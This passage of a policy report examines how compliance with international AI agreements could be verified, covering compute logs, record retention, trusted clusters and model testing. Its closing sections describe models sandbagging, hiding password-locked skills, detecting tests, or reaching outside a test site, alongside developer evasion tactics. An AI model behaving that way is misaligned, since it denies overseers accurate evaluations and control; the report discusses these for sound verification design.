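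Faster hardware should reduce this overhead, but a single new chip is unlikely to be enough. AI accelerators get their speed from circuits for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which are poorly suited to the exact arithmetic on 31- to 256-bit numbers that proofs need. Proofs also use far more data than the model itself. Proving one fine-tuning step for a model with 7 billion weights needs about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the software works through one layer at a time.

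Xia and colleagues measured six proof systems and found that the operation that took the most time depended on the system and the length of the input, so a chip that speeds up one operation may leave the developer waiting for another. They also reviewed 20 designs for faster proof hardware. Only three came with tests on machine-learning models, all of them convolutional networks, an older type used mainly for images.

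### Choosing between reruns and proofs

| | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof |
|---|---|---|
| Computation per sample | At most about as much as the original work | About 72 to 94 times prompt processing with FlashProve; about 1,000 times the original for small fine-tuning steps |
| Trust | Both sides must trust the cluster that receives the weights | The weights stay with the developer; the verifier relies on the proof system, the checking program and the source of the model's commitment |
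| Developer's software | Complete records and saved random numbers; reproducible arithmetic for the tightest checks | For strict FlashProve proofs, a whole-number model that chooses tokens predictably |

Recomputation looks like the better choice for most declared work, particularly training, if the two sides can agree on a trusted cluster. It works with existing models, and its main technical weakness, the tolerance for rounding, shrinks as developers make their software more reproducible. Proofs become attractive if a developer refuses to let its weights leave its premises, or if many governments want to check the same result without each sending inspectors. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought that proving which version of a model is running was feasible with current methods and would be commercially useful, so developers may have their own reasons to adopt it. As Ticong notes,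 the verifier would still need an independent source for the model's commitment. Without one, the developer could supply a valid proof for a model that nobody had tested.

Proofs are less reliable for measuring how much computation ran. Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model but fills much of it with zeros or other simple patterns. The provider can then skip most of the arithmetic and still prove every reply, because the replies do follow from the committed weights. A developer could use this to declare far more work than its chips had done and use the saved time for secret training. Inspectors with access to the weights in a trusted cluster could look for such padding, which a zero-knowledge proof would hide from them.

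## What records must a developer keep, and for how long?

Inspectors can use reruns and power readings only to test claims that the developer has already recorded. The developer therefore needs to keep a workload log of what it used each block of chip time for. It also needs to keep the prompts, replies, code, data and weights that inspectors would use to repeat a job sampled from the log.

### Four kinds of work

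Dean and Larsen (2026) set out a detailed design for such a log in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Both are at the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of AI progress. They want companies to move chips from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research, and to publish regular figures that an outside auditor has verified.

This aim explains why the log covers research as well as large training runs. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if companies delay only their training runs, better methods will pile up unused. Progress could then jump once the runs resume, and rivals could steal the methods in the meantime.

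Every entry gives the type of chip, the time window and the number of chip-hours (one accelerator in use for one hour). The other fields depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it used | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and agents it started; the agent that started it |
| External inference | Customer's account | Model, tokens and, usually, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training |
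| Internal inference | Employee's or program's account | Model, tokens and, usually, the transcript | Whether it feeds into training; R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the monitor | Model, tokens and, usually, the transcript | The work it monitors |

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing code and running experiments. The transcript is the full text of the prompts and replies. The developer omits the transcript for customers with "zero data retention", a promise not to store what they send or receive.

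### Two weeks at the example developer

Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks. In that time the example developer's 100,000 accelerators provide 33.6 million chip-hours. A real log would have a vast number of entries, but this one groups them into seven:

| No. | Kind of work | Purpose | Links and notes | Million chip-hours | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R&D | Training the next model | | 13.44 | 40% |
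| 2 | R&D | Experiments on filtering training data | Started by no. 6 | 3.36 | 10% |
| 3 | R&D | Research on detecting deceptive models | | 1.68 | 5% |
| 4 | External inference | Business customers | Zero data retention; not used for training | 7.39 | 22% |
| 5 | External inference | Free chat users | Used for training | 1.01 | 3% |
| 6 | Internal inference | Coding agents | Started no. 2 | 2.69 | 8% |
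| 7 | Monitoring | Checking for misuse | Monitors nos. 4 and 5 | 1.34 | 4% |

The entries add up to 30.91 million chip-hours, which leaves 2.69 million, or 8 per cent, as idle time. To turn the log into a disclosure, the developer sorts the entries by use. Capabilities research takes 58 per cent (the training run, the filtering experiments and the coding agents that ran them), and other research takes 5 per cent. Serving customers takes 25 per cent, including 3 per cent for customers whose conversations the developer trains on, and monitoring takes 4 per cent.

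In Dean and Larsen's own example, capabilities research takes 64 per cent and customer traffic that feeds into training takes another 2 per cent. They appear to count both towards a capabilities total of 66 per cent. Counted the same way, the example developer's total would be 61 per cent.

The log also helps enforce a training cap. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the 13.44 million chip-hours of training come to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a fifth of the 10²⁶ cap.

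The published report would also explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, then moving to financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. They expect a chief executive who could be liable for the figures to have them checked internally.

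Anthropic has already made a much cruder disclosure of this kind. The filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The outlet estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent. These figures are in dollars, cover six months and don't separate safety work from capabilities research. Anthropic also says that it runs its computing as one shared pool, so a verifier could not work out the split from a list of what each building is used for.

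### Different chips and idle chips

The example is simple because all the accelerators are equally fast. Anthropic, by contrast, uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and does not give the proportions, according to Tom's Hardware. Dean and Larsen propose converting every chip to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and publishing the conversion ratios.

No single ratio is right for every job. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* explains that an "operation" can mean different amounts of work on different chip designs. Chips also differ in how they get data to their processors. GPUs and TPUs depend on separate memory stacks, while Groq and Cerebras build the memory into the chip. A chip might therefore be twice as fast as another at training and four times as fast at inference.

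The choice of ratio can greatly change the share of computing that a company reports for research. Suppose a company uses 80,000 H100s only for research and 20,000 newer chips only to serve customers. Research takes 62 per cent of the computing if each newer chip counts as 2.5 H100s, but 50 per cent if each counts as four. A company that wanted to look restrained would pick the higher ratio for the chips that serve customers. The verifier should therefore fix the ratios before the reporting period begins, or at least calculate the shares with several plausible sets. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives both a range and a central estimate for chip supplies in H100-equivalents, although part of the range probably reflects uncertainty about how many chips exist.

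Idle time poses a different problem because a log records only work that took place. Dean and Larsen count three sources of idle time: spare chips ready to replace broken ones, chips that are out of service, and new racks that have not started work. If the developer labels all unaccounted-for time as idle, it can hide secret work there. The example developer's 8 per cent idle time is equivalent to 8,000 accelerators, which could perform about 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough to reach the training cap. Power readings can help confirm that chips were idle, but they are less useful when a job reserves 1,000 chips and needs only 900, because the log will show all 1,000 as busy.

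### Jobs that start other jobs

When a developer uses AI agents for research, a person may start an agent that launches experiments, each of which starts more agents. Dean and Larsen's log links each job to whatever started it and whatever it caused, so an auditor can trace the chain in either direction.

In the sample log, the coding agents count as capabilities research because the log links them to the filtering experiments. Without that link, the developer could describe the agents' 2.69 million chip-hours as ordinary office use, and the reported share of capabilities research would fall from 58 to 50 per cent.

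A developer can also break the chain of records by sending work outside the company. Lifland gives two examples. A company's researchers could use a rival's public model, or a model that officially serves customers could do research that the company then brings back in. In the first case, the chip-hours appear only in the rival's log, as service to a customer. In the second, they appear in the developer's own log, but as external inference. Catching either would require checking who is behind the large customer accounts, preferably across several companies at once.

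### What counts as capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes training more capable models, generating or filtering data, experimenting with algorithms, and any internal inference that supports these activities. They would have AI systems and people work together to sort the entries.

They admit that a precise definition is difficult. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might both reduce accidents and improve the product. Their rule treats it as capabilities research, so a company would have to count some of its safety work toward its capabilities allowance. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the "non-capabilities" category for work that makes AI much more capable.

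As a safeguard, the disclosure would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random with odds proportional to the computing each used. If a tenth of the computing in that category had actually gone to capabilities research, the sample would include at least one such project about 96 per cent of the time. If only a hundredth had, the chance would be 26 per cent. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

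AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing for inference. This blunter rule would avoid most of these problems, because nobody would have to judge the purpose of an experiment. But it would have to cover who receives the outputs, since reinforcement learning also uses inference.

### The 6 per cent estimate

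Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, because companies required to slow down would have strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure, but this figure does not come from a trial audit. In the version on their organisation's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) add that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

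The paper treats using outside computing and misclassifying research as the most worrying ways to evade the system, partly because neither requires anyone to lie outright. A manager under pressure to meet a target, for example, might resolve every doubtful case in the company's favour. The paper therefore recommends that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

Even a 6 per cent error could be large compared with the limit. One version of the proposal caps capabilities research at 15 per cent of computing. If the error is a share of all chip time, a company that reported 15 per cent might really be at 21. Over a year, 6 per cent of the example developer's capacity is about 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations, three-quarters of the training cap. With a log of that quality, inspectors could tell that a company had moved half its chips to other work, but they could not rule out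 a secret training run.

### The evidence behind the hashes

The log's totals may be accurate even if it describes individual jobs falsely. To test a job, the verifier needs the data that the developer committed to when the job ran. For inference, Cankaya and colleagues note that an exact rerun requires the prompt, the reply and the random numbers, as well as records of which requests the chips processed together, which versions of the low-level programs they used and how they divided the work. For training, the developer has to keep the code, the checkpoints and the data in the order in which the model was trained on them.

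Record-keeping requirements are stricter if a network gateway hashes outgoing traffic, because a hash matches only if every byte is the same. The developer must be able to reproduce each reply with all its formatting, such as the identifier, time and model name. It must also keep the keys to any traffic that was still encrypted at the gateway, since losing a key is as bad as losing the record. It can wait until a session ends to release that session's key to a trusted cluster.

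The developer also needs an index, because one hash can cover parts of more than one conversation. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If one reply has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers all of the first reply and 30 tokens of the second. When the verifier picks that hash, the developer has to retrieve both conversations and put the packets back in their original order.

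Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work for each check. At the extreme, a single hash could cover a month of traffic, and checking it would require repeating the whole month's work.

### How much storage?

A developer required to keep all the traffic through a gateway on a 100-gigabit-per-second link would store at most 1.08 petabytes (1,080 terabytes) a day in one direction, or about 394 petabytes a year. These figures assume the link is always full, carrying 12.5 gigabytes a second. Full traffic in both directions would double them.

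Cankaya and colleagues estimate the requirement from the chips instead. On the assumptions behind their figure for the gateway's load (200 million tokens a second, each in 200 bytes of formatting), the replies take up about 1,260 petabytes a year, as much as 3.2 full links would carry. The other sizes in this table are calculations for illustration, except for the figure of one hash per packet, which is also theirs:

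| Record | Assumptions | Petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Replies, kept by the developer | One token per packet | 1,260 a year |
| Hashes, kept by the verifier | One per packet | 200 a year |
| Hashes, kept by the verifier | One per 100 packets | 2 a year |
| Checkpoints | 1,000 copies of a model with a trillion weights | 14 per training run |
| Training text | 20 trillion tokens at four bytes each | 0.08 per training run |

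The checkpoints are larger than the finished model because they also contain extra numbers for each weight, which are needed to resume a training run exactly. With a common training method, these bring the total to about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint at every step of a 58-day run, with a step every 6.2 seconds, would require about 11,000 petabytes, nine times as much as storing a year of replies.

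Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives to store a year of replies would cost about €22.5 million, based on €500 for a 28-terabyte drive in early 2026. They put this at less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre of that size. The estimate excludes the servers that hold the drives and any second copies.

Cankaya and colleagues also think better data management could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude. Most of the 200 bytes per token is formatting, and a bare token needs only about two. If the developer could reproduce the formatting exactly on request, a year of replies would shrink to roughly 13 petabytes. Prompts would then need more storage than replies. The paper treats prompts as negligible next to the formatted replies, but it allows for prompts with 20 times as many tokens as the replies. At two bytes per token, those prompts would take up some 250 petabytes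 a year. Images and video would add more.

### How long to keep it

According to Cankaya and colleagues, a developer has to keep the data for as long as the agreement requires, or for as long as the developer wants to be able to demonstrate compliance. They do not propose a fixed period, but their storage estimate assumes one year.

How long a developer should keep records depends on when the verifier can ask for them. If the verifier had to choose its samples within 30 days, the developer could then delete the rest and would never hold more than about 104 petabytes of replies, even with all the formatting. But if a whistleblower came forward after six months, there would be nothing left to check. As a compromise, the developer could keep a random thousandth of the records for several years, which would take up about 1.3 petabytes for each year of traffic. The verifier would have to choose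 that thousandth after the developer had committed to all the records.

Developers need to keep training records for longer, and these are cheap enough to store. They need to keep them because inspectors may ask how a model was made at any time while the developer is using it or building new models from its weights. If the developer deleted the checkpoints when training finished, it could later present a second stretch of training as a fresh start. Hashes of the starting and final weights take up almost no space, so an agreement could require the parties to keep them for as long as it is in force.

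### Customers with zero data retention

For customers with zero data retention, Dean and Larsen's log still records the account, model, chip type, time window and tokens, but leaves out the transcript. The disclosed figures therefore still add up, but recomputation does not work because there is no prompt to rerun and no reply to compare. The gateway will have hashed the traffic, but nobody can produce the data that match the hashes.

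This would make 22 per cent of the example developer's computing impossible to sample. If the rule allowed only tested models, the developer could evade it by giving these customers an untested one. It could also open a customer account in another company's name, claim zero data retention for it, and run its own research agents there.

One remedy would be for the developer to delay deletion for up to an hour while the verifier chooses its samples, then delete everything else. At the load that Cankaya and colleagues assume, 22 per cent of the example developer's traffic comes to about 32 terabytes an hour, which fits on two large drives. Customers would have to agree that a trusted cluster might process a few of their messages, and a bank or hospital with a strict contract could refuse. Data-protection law may also be an obstacle.

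Alternatively, customers could keep their own copies and supply them on request. This would work for honest customers, but a developer that secretly controlled a customer account would supply whatever records suited it. Limiting the share of chips that may serve zero-retention customers would be cruder but easier to enforce, because the log already contains the information needed to check it.

### Who holds the records, and what a gap means

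Because the verifier receives only hashes, the one readable copy of the data belongs to the party under inspection, which can destroy it.

The cloud companies that rent 50,000 accelerators to the example developer should have their own records of which chips it used and when, because they bill for that use. An auditor could compare these records with the log, although the cloud companies would not normally know what the chips were computing. No outside company has a similar record for the 50,000 accelerators that the developer owns.

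A missing record can be innocent, because drives break and replies stop halfway when a chip fails. But Cankaya and colleagues point out that the developer controls when a connection drops or a machine appears to fail, so it could fake failures to cover up missing replies or even to send signals. If a reply can have up to 8,000 tokens, the point at which it stops can encode about 13 bits. At normal failure rates, this adds up to only about a kilobit a day for 200,000 accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues suggest screening the hashed traffic for suspicious failure rates.

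The greater danger is that the developer loses records on purpose. Suppose 0.1 per cent of its records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, of which about three will be false. If the developer keeps only one copy and 1.5 per cent of drives fail each year, about 48 of the 3,200 could be missing by accident. If the verifier allowed 48 gaps, the developer could easily delete the three false records and blame drive failure. With a second copy on drives that fail independently, fewer than one of the 3,200 should be missing, even if nobody replaces a broken drive all year. The agreement should therefore require two copies and count a missing record as a failed check unless the developer can show what happened to it.

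Refusing to hand over a record that exists is more serious. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make refusal itself a violation. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do better to withhold evidence than to falsify it.

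## How can outsiders examine a secret model without taking it away?

A developer's records can show which model it served, but not whether that model could help someone build a biological weapon. If a rule allows only tested models, an examiner has to run the model on test questions. The developer will want to be sure that this testing does not expose its weights or trade secrets.

### What the examiner needs

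The examiner must have the right version of the model. The developer's commitment to its weights can confirm this, and recomputation or a cryptographic proof can link the tested file to the replies users receive. MIRI suggests checking that the code matches too. The same weights can look weaker in a test if the code around them cuts answers short or withholds tools that customers have.

A passing result applies only to the version whose hash the examiner checked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, notes that companies often update their systems without letting outside assessors examine the new version. An agreement would have to specify which updates require a full test.

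The examiner also needs to test the model with its safeguards on and off. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that block harmful prompts and replies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators can estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities by switching off the classifiers and using a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse. That limit is roughly what a thief who stole the weights might get out of them. Tests with the safeguards on show what an ordinary user could get.

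A helpful-only version usually has different weights from the public model, and therefore a different hash. A dishonest developer could hand over a helpful-only version of a weaker model, and comparing hashes would not reveal the switch. The examiner would need evidence that both versions came from the same original, perhaps from repeating the short stage of training that separates them.

Checking some rules also requires access to code and training data. For example, questioning the finished model might not reveal that a developer broke a ban on training with certain research about dangerous viruses. The 20 trillion tokens of training text in the earlier storage example take up 80 terabytes, so the examiner would have to search them with software.

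### How deep the access goes

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, partly because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| Level | What the examiner can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
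| AL2 (grey-box) | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each token | Substantial | Large improvements in ability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also see all internal calculations and train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the result decides whether the model is released |

Deeper access to a model lets examiners measure rare behaviour with fewer tests. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An examiner who can only read replies would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. An examiner who can read the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer in a single pass, though the model might express the same idea in many other ways.

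Giving evaluators deeper access to a model exposes more about it. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could use token probabilities to infer details of the model's size and design. An evaluator allowed to train the model further or study its classifiers could learn how to get around its safeguards. The researchers think companies can probably manage these risks with access controls, legal agreements and interfaces that provide some internal measurements but not the weights.

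The length of an examiner's access also limits what they can test. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods ranged from no time before release to more than 20 working days. The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short visit leaves little time to fix a faulty test or design a new one, which would be less of a problem for an examiner who works permanently inside the company.

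According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators in December 2025 had only the access that ordinary users had. A few government institutes had tried deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers agree secure facilities can make deeper access possible, but it also reports a gap between what could be built and what companies use. Evaluators still depend on companies' goodwill, which would be a poor basis for a treaty.

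### On the developer's computers

Remote access is the easiest arrangement. The examiner sends test questions over the internet, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and the developer can limit which internal values it returns. But because the developer runs those computers, it can read the questions and may be able to answer them with a different model. If it keeps the questions, it can train its next model to do well on them.

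Testing on the developer's premises reduces some of these problems. Inspectors can see the machines, check hashes and read documents the developer would not send out. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries already use escorts, staff screening and on-site reading rooms for this purpose. However, the developer still owns the machines, so the verifier must either trust those machines or bring its own.

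Confidential computing could in principle protect both sides wherever the machine is, and the pilot with Anthropic mentioned earlier used it for that purpose. But a developer with a government's help could attack a chip in its own building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), note that Nvidia did not design the confidential computing on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. This is a strong reason to test the most sensitive models somewhere the developer does not control alone.

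### Inside a trusted cluster

Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster in which the verifier supplies, secures and operates the chips, so it has reason to believe the results. The developer's side controls the room that houses the chips. It blocks unapproved cables, shields the room against radio signals, watches what appears on the screens and checks that people leaving do not carry data out. A bribed guard could defeat these precautions, but the developer already runs that risk in its own data centres.

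A cluster used only for testing can be small. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would just fit in the memory of 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, so a few dozen could run it.

The type of chip is a harder problem, because the verifier may distrust the developer's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer could convert its code to run on the verifier's chips. The converted model would round numbers slightly differently, so the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to accept. Imitating the original chip in software would avoid the conversion, but one expert told them that this takes about 10,000 times as much computing.

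### A data centre that both sides control

Harack and colleagues propose a "neutral mutually verified data center", which the two sides would build, maintain and guard together. A third country or an international institution would run it, preferably in a state not closely aligned with either side. Nothing could enter or leave unless both sides agreed.

Each side would compare the building with its plans and check every machine and connection. Inspectors would spend the most time on site during the early phase, then return for repairs, random checks and disputes. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and motion sensors would help reveal tampering.

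The developer would send encrypted weights, code or records to the site, and the verifier would send its tests. Couriers could carry the encrypted drives and the keys separately, so the site would not need an internet connection. Three 28-terabyte drives could hold even the 80 terabytes of training text. The site's machines would check that the decrypted files matched the developer's earlier commitments, run the tests, give both sides the result and delete the sensitive data.

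A stricter version would stop the developer from using a new model until it passed the test. The model could leave the training site only if it was encrypted twice, once with the developer's key and once with the verifier's. The verifier would release its key after the model passed. This would give the developer a strong reason to cooperate, but the verifier could delay a rival's product by inventing doubts about the result.

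Automated tests may miss something a person would notice, so Harack and colleagues allow for human assessors. The assessors could study parts of the evidence the developer had agreed to show them, then send out one bit, a yes or a no, for each judgment. The researchers suggest the signal could even be a flag visible from far outside the building.

Human assessors cannot erase what they have seen, though. Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from working for any state or major AI company for some years. At the extreme, assessors might have to live in an isolated place for years, which the researchers consider unworkable in most cases. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor's memory could be wiped, but they do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

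Securing the site is the main obstacle. Harack and colleagues write that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and that no civilian AI data centre is believed able to resist a serious attack by a capable state. Cutting the site off from outside networks helps, but then the two governments cannot watch it remotely. Each might also insist on being able to destroy every memory device if someone seized the building. The researchers treat the feasibility of such a site as a major open question for AI verification.

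### How much can a yes or no reveal?

A thousand yes-or-no answers contain 125 bytes of information, while the example model's weights contain two trillion bytes. Nobody could copy the model that way, but many valuable secrets are much smaller. Twenty well-chosen answers can pick out one possibility from about a million, so a verifier that could ask anything could soon learn how many layers the model has or how much data the developer used.

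The developer will want to inspect the tests, while the verifier wants to keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest that both sides review the program that runs the tests. The questions would stay hidden, but the developer could run its own checks on them inside the secure site, such as confirming that they are all about biology. The researchers concede that such checks may never be perfect. Limiting the number of answers would also help.

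A bare "no" is also hard to interpret. The model may be dangerous, the test may be faulty, or someone may have loaded the wrong file. Baker and colleagues describe compromises in which auditors receive a fixed amount of further information, such as which part of a declaration needs a closer look. The parties should agree on that amount in advance so that they don't have to negotiate over secrets during a dispute.

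### Does more assurance always expose more secrets?

An August 2026 article in the American defence and security publication War on the Rocks argues that these difficulties make one another worse. Additional checks may expose something of strategic value, but limiting what inspectors see leaves more doubt. Better AI makes inspectors more likely to catch a violation, but also lets them infer more from the same data. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand further checks.

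In the 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were at issue because earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

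AI data centres pose a similar problem because permitted and forbidden work can take place in the same building. An inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a country can gather computing power, or which sites do military work. The article therefore calls for "filterability", the ability of a monitoring system to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected side should be able to confirm what the system collected, kept and disclosed. According to the article, it is conjecture whether this can work against a determined state.

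Designs that release only hashes protect the weights well, but the timing of the hashes can still reveal other information. If the example developer sends a new hash whenever it changes its public model, the verifier learns its release schedule. The developer could hide the schedule by sending a hash every day and mixing a new secret random number into each one, so that even an unchanged file produces a different hash. But then the verifier couldn't tell from the hashes alone that the weights had stayed the same, which it needs to know for the accelerators reserved for inference. It could still confirm this in a trusted cluster, where the developer would reveal the random numbers. Hiding the schedule this way would take more computing and staff time.

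Some checks add assurance and reveal almost nothing. Harack and colleagues argue that most seals and tamper sensors would not affect the developer's security. Power meters can reveal more. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that 1,000 power readings a second from one accelerator can leak data even when confidential computing is on, and Kimpson's signature check took about 200,000 readings a second. A meter that covers many accelerators and takes a few readings a second should be much safer, but worse at finding a single chip being used for secret training.

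The War on the Rocks argument is therefore stronger for some secrets than for others. Hashes and yes-or-no results can protect weights, code and users' conversations while still letting the verifier test them. They are much less effective at hiding how many chips a country has, when the chips are busy and how often they break down, because the verifier has to account for chip time. The article warns that a rival could combine such figures with satellite images and job advertisements, and could analyse stored data again years later with better AI. Having the verifier delete its data quickly would reduce that risk, but the inspected state would have to trust that no copies remained.

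### Keeping a dangerous test contained

Testing a model's hacking ability could harm bystanders if the model reached real systems instead of practice targets. The danger grows when examiners switch off the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model to help carry out a real cyberattack. The test site therefore has to contain the model as well as protect its secrets.

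The safest test site has no physical connection to the internet. If a connection is unavoidable, the site needs at least two barriers that different people set up and check, so that one wrong setting can't connect a test to the outside world. Harack and colleagues describe a layered boundary like this, with a monitored gateway around each group of machines and another around the whole building. They designed it to catch a cheating developer, but it could also reveal a model trying to reach systems outside its test. Before each session, staff should try to reach the outside from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails and sets off an alarm. The practice targets should have invented names and addresses, and no working passwords for real systems.

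The site should also keep copies of a model from communicating with one another unless the test requires it. The site needs live monitoring, logs that the model cannot alter, and a person on duty who can cut the power. These precautions matter even more at a jointly run site, where a test that escaped could look like an attack by one government on another.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations after its incidents. An agreement would need a rule for such interruptions. If a developer could release models while testing was suspended, it would benefit from a long suspension. If releases had to wait for testing to resume, a fault at the test site could stop all of them.

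### What a pass leaves uncertain

Isolation makes tests less realistic. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot by itself verify work that uses outside tools such as the internet. Examiners can build a simulated internet inside the site, but a model that does badly there might do better on the real one.

Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Another examiner might find it by writing better prompts, giving the model better tools or training it a little further. MIRI judges that in 2026 AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but thinks evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed development.

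A model may also perform below its real ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to show a dangerous skill only when the prompt contains a password. The model might also detect tests on its own and respond more cautiously than it does with users, since test questions rarely resemble ordinary requests. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open problems in evaluation.

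Deeper access offers some protection against misleading test results. Charnock and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can help show whether a model that did poorly refused the task or couldn't do it, though the model may not write down its real reasons. Examiners could also mix test questions with real users' requests, taken from the records that the developer has to keep. If the model behaved differently when it received the test questions alone, examiners would have reason to distrust its score.

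Chance affects the result too. Suppose a model passes if it answers fewer than half of the dangerous questions correctly, and its true rate is 48 per cent. With 100 questions, chance typically moves the score by about five percentage points, so the model would fail about 38 per cent of the time. With 2,500 questions, the typical error falls to about one point and the failure rate to about 2 per cent. If only a yes or no may leave the site, the verifier cannot see how close the score was, so the agreement has to set the number of questions and the margin in advance.

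## Who does the checking, and how many people are needed?

The tools still need people to run them. Engineers must install and repair the gateways, inspectors must make sure nobody trains a model while a meter records its reference, and a model's test score depends partly on how well the examiner writes prompts. An agreement would therefore need a substantial workforce on both sides, and some of the necessary skills are scarce.

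### The jobs on each side

The verifier's site inspectors would compare chips with the register, check seals and cameras, and watch repairs. Its hardware and network engineers would maintain the taps and meters. Machine-learning evaluators would test models and judge whether a mismatch in a rerun came from rounding or a substituted model. Analysts would compare the workload log with power readings, network hashes and the cloud companies' bills.

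*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of inspection visit. At a data centre, inspectors assess the size of the site and check that its hardware complies with the agreement. At a chip factory, they work out how many chips it makes and check that production follows the agreement's rules on hardware. At the developer's offices, they interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. The researchers think data-centre visits would probably reveal forbidden training only if the chips kept activity logs. Arriving at short notice would not change this much, because a developer can stop a job before the inspectors reach the racks. Surprise visits are better suited to finding an extra cable or 5,000 missing chips, because a developer cannot fix those problems so quickly.

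The verifier also needs security staff to protect what it learns. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models and assesses the companies that build them, is much smaller than a treaty body would be, but attackers have already targeted it. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody used a stolen key to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked in either case. To guard against slips by its own staff, METR also gives each unreleased model a codename, which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows the developer, according to its account of how it protects confidential information (METR, 2026).

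The developer needs engineers to run the log and retrieve records, escorts for the inspectors, and people who can explain an alarm. At the two rented sites, the cloud companies' staff could escort inspectors, but the developer would still have to answer questions about its work.

### An estimate for three sites

Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person works 1,600 hours a year after leave, illness and training, the post requires about 5.5 people. The table applies this to the example developer's three data centres.

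Three of the assumptions have some basis in evidence. The number of repairs follows from the failure rate in Meta's Llama 3 training, and the number of alarms comes from the simulations of meters that each cover 100 accelerators. The staffing level of six matches the size of the teams that METR and Apollo Research have agreed to place inside AI companies. The other staffing levels are illustrative.

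| Job | Assumption | Verifier's staff | Developer's and hosts' staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors and escorts | Two of each on duty at all times at every site | 33 | 33 |
| Watching repairs | 48 a day, one hour each; the developer's technicians are there anyway | 11 | 0 |
| Hardware and network engineers | Four per site for the verifier, two for the developer | 12 | 6 |
| Following up alarms | Two a day, eight hours each for both sides | 4 | 4 |
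| Running and guarding a trusted cluster | Two people from each side on duty at all times | 11 | 11 |
| Testing models | Two teams of six; four developer staff to assist them | 12 | 4 |
| Logs and stored records | Eight analysts; ten developer engineers | 8 | 10 |
| Management, legal work and interpreting | One-fifth of the staff above | 18 | 14 |
| **Total** | | **109** | **82** |

The false-alarm rate could change this estimate more than any other assumption. Kimpson's single-chip test implies 11,400 false alarms an hour if every accelerator has a separate alarm. Even at ten minutes per alarm, the verifier would need about 10,400 people to investigate them.

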